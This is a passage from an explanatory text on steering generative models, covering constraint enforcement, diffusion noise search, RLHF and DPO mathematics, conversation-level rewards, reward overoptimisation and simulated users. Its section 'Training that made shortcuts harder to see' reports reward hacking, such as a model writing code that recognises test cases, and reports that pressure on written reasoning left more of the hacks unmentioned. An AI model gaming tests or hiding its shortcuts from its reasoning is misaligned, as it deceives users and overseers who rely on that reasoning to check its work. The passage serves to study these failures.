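If a picture's average brightness must be 0.5 and is currently 0.6, the closest allowed picture has every pixel 0.1 darker, provided no pixel falls below black. Copying the original pixels back outside an edited area is also a projection, onto the set of pictures that match the original there. If the program projects after the last step, the result always meets the constraint. Projecting only then can leave visible seams, so a program may also project during generation so that the model can blend the edited area with the rest. Projection takes little compute when a formula gives the closest allowed picture, but no such formula exists for a constraint like "Taylor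 looks pleased".

A third approach searches for better starting noise. If the model adds no fresh noise along the way, the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the result. The program can therefore generate an output, score it, adjust the noise in the direction that raises the score, and try again. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, did this with video models that predict what will happen after a robot or car acts. For example, they looked for plausible videos in which a robot drops an open bag and coffee beans spill out. A second model watched each video and judged whether the event had occurred, and the score was

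log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no)

Changing the noise too much produces implausible videos, because the model wasn't trained on such noise. A vector of a million random numbers almost always has a length close to 1,000, the square root of a million, so Seo and colleagues penalise other lengths. They also penalise patterns among the numbers. These penalties keep the noise looking random but don't guarantee that the video is realistic or that the search finds the event. Every adjustment requires generating another video, although an approximation avoids calculating the gradient through every denoising step. The method raised the share of risky actions detected from 54 to 94 per cent, and choosing safer actions raised a robot's success rate from 39 to 71 per cent.

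Text generators can use diffusion too. Discrete diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill in tokens over several rounds, in any order. Once a token is in place, it normally stays there even if it turns out to be a mistake. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement*, introduced IterRef, which blanks out some tokens, has the model fill them in again, and accepts the new version with probability

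min(1, exp((*r*(new) − *r*(old)) ÷ α))

A version with a higher reward always replaces the old one. If α is 0.1 and the reward falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the search accepts the new version with probability exp(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. Accepting some worse versions keeps the search from getting stuck. The random Sudoku repairs described earlier worked similarly, but without a reward to decide which changes to keep.

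Lee, Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated refinement converges on the distribution in which each text's original probability is multiplied by exp(*r* ÷ α). Because this constraint is soft and the proof requires the number of rounds to grow without limit, there is no guarantee about a particular text after a few rounds. To reduce computation, the program can reuse rejected candidates and refine at only some stages of generation. With one of the models tested, IterRef reached higher rewards for sentiment, grammar and fluency than four rival methods did with 16 times the computation. The test used the same rewards to guide and score the texts, so it can't show whether readers would prefer the results.

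### Easy, hard and impossible constraints

A constraint that is easy to check may still be hard to meet well. A program can count words and end the text after the 300th, which guarantees a toast of at most 300 words. But the toast may stop halfway through a joke, because the model was not instructed to wrap up sooner. Schemas have a similar limitation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* notes that a schema fixes the shape of an output but not its intent. For example, a form can have every field in the right place and still give Taylor's name as Tyler.

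Tone is much harder to constrain because no parser can list the tokens that keep a toast casual. Banning "aforementioned" might lead the model to write "previously referenced", and would also rule out a joke that uses the word to mock pompous speakers. A program can score finished drafts and reject those below a threshold, but this guarantees only that the accepted drafts score well, and the scorer can be wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drafts have the right tone, and the scorer passes 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. It passes 180 good drafts and 80 bad ones, so 31 per cent of the drafts that meet this hard constraint have the wrong tone.

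Constraints can also contradict each other. For example, five stories of at least 80 words each cannot fit in a toast of at most 300 words. Rejection sampling would run forever, and under the Lagrangian method at least one multiplier would keep rising. Masking can fail after three stories, because until then each rule still seemed satisfiable on its own. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ordinary constrained decoding assumes at least one legal token always remains, and that without one the program has to backtrack. The conflict is harder to notice with fixed penalties, because the program still returns a compromise, perhaps three long stories or five rushed ones, depending on the penalties. It would be better to tell the user about the conflict and ask which requirement matters more.

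### Turning a user's words into a constraint

These methods enforce the rule they are given, so the result depends on whether the rule matches what the user meant. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes the programs a model tends to write, the programs that would do the job, and the programs the constraint allows. When the allowed programs matched those that would do the job, constrained decoding helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one. When they don't match, the constraint can allow outputs the user doesn't want or forbid outputs the user does want.

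Forbidding good outputs is the harder error to notice. If "keep it short" becomes a limit of 400 words, the user will see a long toast and complain, but if the limit is 100 words, they will see only very short toasts and may conclude that the model can't write a better one. To find this error, someone has to generate drafts without the constraint and show the user some that it would have rejected. The user's reaction to drafts just over the limit can also show whether the constraint should be hard or soft. If they would gladly accept 310 words for a better ending, a 300-word limit should be soft.

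It is still unclear whether software can reliably translate ordinary requests into constraints, especially requests about qualities such as tone. To test this, people could bring their own writing tasks and state one requirement in their own words. The software would turn the requirement into a rule, and a model would write drafts without enforcing it. Participants would judge whether each draft met their requirement, without knowing whether it passed the rule, and judge the same drafts again a week later. People's standards can shift as they see examples, so even a perfect translation wouldn't always agree with them. A reasonable standard is that the rule disagrees with a person no more often than the person's two sets of judgments disagree with each other. Wrongly allowed and wrongly forbidden drafts would be counted separately.

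The participants would then judge new drafts written with the rule enforced. If the rule matched their judgments on ordinary drafts but not on these, it would be good enough for checking a model's work but not for steering the model.

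## Reinforcement learning from a reward that stands for intent

Reinforcement learning trains a preference into the model's weights, whereas most ways of enforcing a constraint leave the weights unchanged and have to be applied again for every request. The preference must be expressed as a reward that can score any output, and this reward is only a proxy for what the user wants. The reward may come from a formula, a set of tests or a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer. Reinforcement learning with this kind of reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

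A model trained on reward alone would drift towards whatever scores highest, including nonsense that the scorer happens to rate well. The standard objective therefore also penalises changes from the original model:

maximise E[*r*(*y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, and *r*(*y*) is the reward for output *y*. KL, which also appears in self-distillation, measures how far apart two distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

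For any given request, the distribution that does best on this objective is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities total 1. Substituting this formula into the objective turns it into β log *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π\*, so no other distribution can do better.

Suppose a model writes one kind of toast with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9, and the first has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. At a β of 0.5, the formula multiplies the first probability by exp(2), or 7.39, which raises the better toast's share to 0.739 ÷ (0.739 + 0.9), or 0.45. At a β of 0.25, the multiplier is 54.6 and the share is 0.86. Writing only the better toast would earn more reward, but at a β of 0.5 the objective would fall from 0.25 to −0.15, because the penalty for moving that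 far from the original model is 0.5 × log 10, or 1.15.

Only differences in reward matter, since adding the same amount to every reward cancels out. An output with zero probability stays at zero, so this kind of training makes good outputs more common but doesn't make new ones possible. IterRef, the text-diffusion method described in the previous section, is designed to sample from a distribution of the same form without changing the model's weights.

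### How training changes the weights

Nobody can list every possible toast to calculate *Z*, so training approaches the formula by trial and error. In GRPO, the method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with prompt search, the model writes several outputs for the same request and a scorer gives each one a reward. The program subtracts the group's average from each reward to get that output's advantage. It then adjusts the weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and repeats the process with new outputs.

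The adjustment follows the direction

advantage × ∇ log π(*y*)

where ∇ means the change in the weights that would raise the quantity after it fastest. A text's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so every token in a good draft gets the same credit, including those that made it no better. It can take many drafts for this misplaced credit to average out.

In the customer-support example from the first section, the model gives the token "escalate case" a probability of 0.202. Suppose the computer draws that token and the result receives an above-average reward. If training could adjust the raw scores directly, it would raise that token's score in proportion to 1 − 0.202 and lower every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. With a step of 0.5, the probability of "escalate case" would rise to 0.33. In a real model, the raw scores for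 all requests depend on the same weights, so the change also affects other requests.

A diffusion model has no tokens, but the fresh noise added at each step serves a similar purpose. The network predicts an average next canvas, μ, and the program draws the actual one, *x*, from a bell curve around it with standard deviation σ. Apart from a constant, the log probability of that draw is

−‖*x* − μ‖² ÷ 2σ²

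If the finished picture scores above average, training moves each step's prediction towards the canvas that resulted after random noise was added. For example, if the network predicted a brightness of 0.50 for a pixel and the noise made it 0.53, the prediction for similar canvases moves up a little, or down if the picture scored below average. This method needs fresh noise at each step, so engineers have to add some during training if the sampler normally adds none. If the scorer is a neural network, they can instead calculate how each change to the picture would affect the score.

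### Learning from choices without a reward model

A reward model usually assumes that people choose output *w* over output *l* with probability

σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and σ now stands for a function rather than the width of a bell curve. A reward gap of 1 means that people choose *w* about 73 per cent of the time. The usual procedure fits the rewards to many recorded choices, then trains the model on them.

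Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, combines the two stages. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

*r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*

The difficult term, *Z*, is the same for both outputs, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The probability that people prefer *w* becomes

σ(β log[π(*w*) ÷ π₀(*w*)] − β log[π(*l*) ÷ π₀(*l*)])

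and training adjusts π until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. In the example with a β of 0.25, the better toast's probability rose 8.58-fold and the other's fell to 0.157 of its original value. The logarithms are 2.15 and −1.85, and a quarter of the difference between them is 1, which is the original reward gap.

DPO needs no separate reward model, but people's choices are still a proxy for what the user wants. A fixed collection of pairs contains no judgments about new kinds of output that the model starts producing during training. If people chose *w* every time, no finite gap between the two responses' log-probabilities would fit the data perfectly, so training can keep widening the gap long after the user would notice any benefit.

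### Rewarding the route to an output

All of this rewards finished outputs, which teaches a model to make what scores well on average. Training can also reward the process by which a user reaches a particular goal. In their image-suggestion experiment, Vafa and colleagues left the image model unchanged and trained the mechanism that suggested alternatives. Their objective was to

maximise over φ: E[*r*(*h*(*m*, *r* | φ))]

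where φ contains the settings of the suggestion mechanism, *h* is the picture the user ends up with, and the average runs over users with different goals. This reward has no preference between cats and lighthouses. It is high when someone who wants a lighthouse gets close to the one they had in mind.

The image model makes a picture from a long list of numbers, which combines random noise with a numerical version of the prompt. To suggest a variation, the program adds a random change to that list. The trained policy controls only the size of the change, based on how many attempts the user has made and whether they kept their last picture or switched. Large changes may be useful at the start, and smaller ones once the user begins to reject suggestions.

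Training with real people would have required a great many of them, so a simulated user replaced them. It started from prompts that people had written earlier and always chose the picture closest to the goal according to DreamSim, a network that estimates how similar two images look to people. The reward was the DreamSim similarity between the final picture and the goal, which the policy could not access.

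The 500 real participants then had five attempts each, and those who used suggestions couldn't change their first prompt. The last picture was closer than the first in 74.2 per cent of cases with the trained policy and 54.7 per cent with rewritten prompts. The average gain in similarity was 0.053 with the policy and 0.025 with rewritten prompts.

Most of the reliable benefit seems to come from offering users suggested pictures, even without reinforcement learning. Untrained suggestions reached 62.0 per cent, and reinforcement learning added 12.2 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 7 points if the groups are independent. On the abstract tile patterns it added 3.9 points with a standard error of about 4, although the average size of the improvement rose more clearly there. The policy was trained to improve its DreamSim score, and DreamSim also measured the final results,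 although in a separate check it ranked image models in roughly the same order as human raters. The image model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is old and has only 860 million parameters. Users of a newer model might start closer to their goals and have less to gain.

### Scoring a whole conversation

Rewarding each reply on its own discourages a model from asking questions, because a question contains none of the finished work. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reply for the conversation it leads to. In the paper's example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote one at once, but also converted everything to lower case and removed common words without asking. A scorer of immediate helpfulness rated that reply above a set of questions about what the user needed, but rated the questions much higher when it was also given the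 next two or three turns.

The reward for a conversation *t* with goal *g* is

*R*(*t*, *g*) = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The first term measures task success by comparing the final result with a reference answer. The second penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and the third is a language model's rating of interactivity from 0 to 1. To score one reply, the program has a simulated user continue the conversation several times and averages the results. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and computation.

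Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. These are the results in simulation, on scales of 0 to 100, for a version trained with DPO on new conversations:

| | Similarity to target document | Programs passing tests | Maths answers correct | Interactivity when writing documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| Original model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
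| Trained model | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

The jump in interactivity is the least informative result, since training rewarded something very similar. The test with people is more convincing. Each of 201 participants wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Those who used the trained model reported 17.6 per cent higher satisfaction than those who used the original, and finished 10.4 per cent sooner. They were also 15.6 per cent faster than those who used the original with a prompt telling it to ask questions, which often made it ask unnecessary ones. Some participants still complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

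In a separate test on questions about short passages, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3 per cent, but answered only 72.3 per cent of clear questions directly, down from 90.4 per cent. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the trained model does better than the original only when at least a third of questions are ambiguous.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers encourages a model to commit to an answer even when the request is vague. *ICPO* (2026) starts from this method but changes the reward according to whether the instruction is ambiguous. This raised performance in multi-turn conversations by an average of 75 per cent while preserving performance on single requests.

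A reward for the final answer alone can't tell a good questioner from a tiresome one. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, measure regret, the value a model loses compared with a reference policy for asking questions:

regret = value under the reference policy − value under the model's policy

On factual questions and product recommendations, models with similar accuracy differed considerably in how efficiently they asked clarifying questions and whether they stopped once the user's meaning was clear.

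### When a higher reward stops helping

Because every reward is a proxy, more training on it may eventually make outputs worse for the user. The argument runs as follows:

1. The reward rates some outputs higher than the user would.
2. These overrated outputs are especially common among those with the very highest rewards.
3. Stronger optimisation moves probability towards the highest rewards.
4. The user would value those outputs less than the ones they replace.

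Therefore, beyond some point, the reward keeps rising while the value to the user falls.

Suppose a scorer rates toasts by how many jokes they contain. Ordinary toasts get a reward of 0 and are worth 0 to the user, and good ones get 1 and are worth 1. A toast that is one long string of jokes gets 1.5, but the user would be embarrassed to read it, so it is worth −1. Before training, 90 per cent of toasts are ordinary, 9.9 per cent are good and 0.1 per cent are strings of jokes. The formula for π\* then gives:

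| | Good toasts (per cent) | Strings of jokes (per cent) | Average reward | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 22.9 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| β = 0.25 | 80.6 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.1 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 1.30 | −0.20 |

Moderate training helps a great deal, but the last model would seem the best to anyone who checked only the reward. The kind of toast that becomes most common during training might not appear among a few hundred read beforehand.

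The first premise is almost always true, but it isn't enough. If the reward equals the user's value plus random error, and both have the same bell-shaped spread, an output that scores 2 points above average is worth 1 point above average, and one that scores 4 is worth 2. Stronger optimisation then still makes outputs better for the user, but only by half as much as the score rises. The argument also needs the second and fourth premises, which hold when there is some way to raise the score while making the output worse for the user. Whether such a way exists depends on the reward, and a model may have to change a lot before it finds one.

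There is good evidence that rewards for text don't always match its value. When Chang and colleagues left side effects out of the training reward, side effects more than doubled. Tests with a clear right answer can also be poor proxies for value. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people act as customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Its reward is 1 if the shop's or airline's database ends in the expected state and 0 otherwise. The participants judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33 per cent of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these judgements may have been wrong, since a customer may not know that the agent booked the wrong flight. The test also has known faults.

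For images, Yan and Cheng list reward exploitation and loss of variety among the known failures of this kind of training. They also note that studies often evaluate pictures with automatic scorers that share assumptions with the training reward. Both scores can then improve without users seeing any difference. In the photo-editing tests described earlier, GPT-Image-1's unfaithful versions got higher preference scores than the originals. Training an editor on that score would probably encourage unfaithful edits, such as retouching people.

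These studies show that a reward can diverge from what users value, but they don't measure users' satisfaction at several strengths of training, so they can't show when stronger training starts to make users less satisfied.

### Capping, combining and stopping

One response is to constrain the reward. If the toast score is capped at 1, a string of jokes earns no more than a good toast. The original model produced good toasts 99 times as often as strings of jokes, and the formula preserves that ratio when rewards are equal, so even at a β of 0.1 the average value to the user is 0.98. But the cap has to be set at the right level. Lagrange multipliers are another way to apply a limit, and they help if someone has thought to measure the property that goes wrong.

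A reward ensemble uses several scorers and takes the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty when they disagree. If a second scorer gives the string of jokes only 0.2, taking the lowest score almost eliminates it. This works when the scorers make different mistakes, but reward models trained on the same people's hurried ratings may all overrate the same outputs.

Early stopping ends training before the damage occurs, or keeps β high enough to prevent it. In the table, stopping at a β of 0.25 gives the user 0.75, which is better than going further but less than the cap achieves. It also requires people to judge new outputs during training, because they can't tell from the reward when to stop.

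### Training that made shortcuts harder to see

Training against bad behaviour can backfire if it targets signs of the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes reveals that the model is taking such a shortcut.

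Evidence of this comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking increased by 26 per cent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

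If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model did not mention about 11 of the first 100 or about 46 of the 126, so the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in vocabulary would then come from the model using fewer telltale words rather than mentioning fewer hacks. This calculation is rough because Google's measures may not be directly comparable.

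Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from view, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in hacking-related words. The reasoning is one of the few places where a user can check how a model interpreted a request, and training that puts direct pressure on it makes it less useful for that.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The Argon figures are a reason to check the work itself for cheating, because a model's reasoning can become cleaner while its solutions get worse.

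### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Training on whole conversations usually depends on simulated users, so the simulators' faults become part of the reward. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to people in behaviour, results and ratings. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

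The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than the human ones. Only 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's, and 49.0 per cent were polite, compared with 15.3 per cent. A typical simulator gave its name, email address and order number at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. People were also more likely to complain when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. The people were paid to play a part, so customers with their own money at stake may differ even more from the simulators.

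Other studies find similar gaps in other settings. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing and found that they missed much of the range of real behaviour. Combining two complementary simulators is a first step towards covering more of it. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated users with 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains and concluded that simulation can make chatbots look better than they are.

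Better instructions don't seem to solve the problem. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Prompts asking for shorter messages changed the length, but a classifier could still rank a simulated session as more artificial than a real one at least 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Changing the simulator's weights closed the gap. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings, some behaviour became more lifelike, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

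An assistant can also adapt too closely to the simulator it trains with. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two copies of a small agent on shop tasks, one with a 20-billion-parameter simulator and the other with a 120-billion-parameter one. After four passes through the tasks, each copy outperformed the other on the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. Each copy was trained only once, and the pattern depended on when training stopped.

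*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. In the study, people compared assistants trained with different simulators. An assistant trained with a simulator called RPUSER earned higher rewards from it, but people preferred that assistant to the untrained one only 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. An assistant trained with a learned model of users won 58.1 per cent of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3 per cent against the one trained with RPUSER.

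A simulator doesn't have to be lifelike in every respect, though. Wu and colleagues' simulated user was an ordinary prompted model, and real writers still benefited. Vafa and colleagues' simulated user could only pick the closest picture, which is roughly what people do when they can see the target. Simulation is probably safest when the interface leaves users few ways to behave, and riskiest when the assistant has to deal with users who are impatient, answer vaguely or change their minds. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulator rate each reply as if it were the user, so that its ratings can serve as the reward. Such ratings may be too favourable, since Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users consistently gave higher ratings than people did.

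### A reward from many people and a goal of one

Even a perfect record of what people prefer may not help a particular user. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a funny retirement toast, 40 per cent prefer a solemn one, and the original model writes each kind half the time. A single reward that fits these choices is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41, higher for funny toasts than for solemn ones. At a β of 1, the trained model writes funny toasts 60 per cent of the time, which matches the population. At a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a funny toast by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so 98 per cent of toasts are funny. Someone who wants a solemn toast but doesn't say so would then need about 60 drafts on average to get one, even though the reward predicts people's choices exactly.

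Stating a preference in the prompt helps because the reward can depend on the request. The people poorly served are therefore mainly those with unusual tastes that they haven't stated or can't describe. Developers could also train a reward on one person's past choices, but these can be out of date. For example, someone who has always picked the funniest draft may now be writing a eulogy. Vafa and colleagues' approach avoids this problem by rewarding progress towards any goal, but it relies on the user to choose at every step.

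It is an open question whether a reward learned from many people can serve one person's present goal, and how much input that person would have to add. Researchers could test this by asking people to bring their own writing tasks, including some that call for something different from their usual taste. A model would write several hundred drafts for each task, and researchers would select the highest-scoring draft under each of three rewards. The first reward would be learned from other people's choices, the second would also use the person's choices on earlier tasks, and the third would use a few choices made during the current task. Participants would rate the selected drafts without knowing which reward was used to select each one.

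Repeating the selection from 4, 32 and 256 drafts would show how well each reward works as optimisation gets stronger. The shared reward would be good enough if people rated its picks as highly as the third reward's, even on their unusual tasks, and if their ratings did not fall as the number of drafts grew. If ratings stayed high only when the reward used choices from the current task, developers would have to collect a little feedback for each task, however many people had contributed to the original reward.
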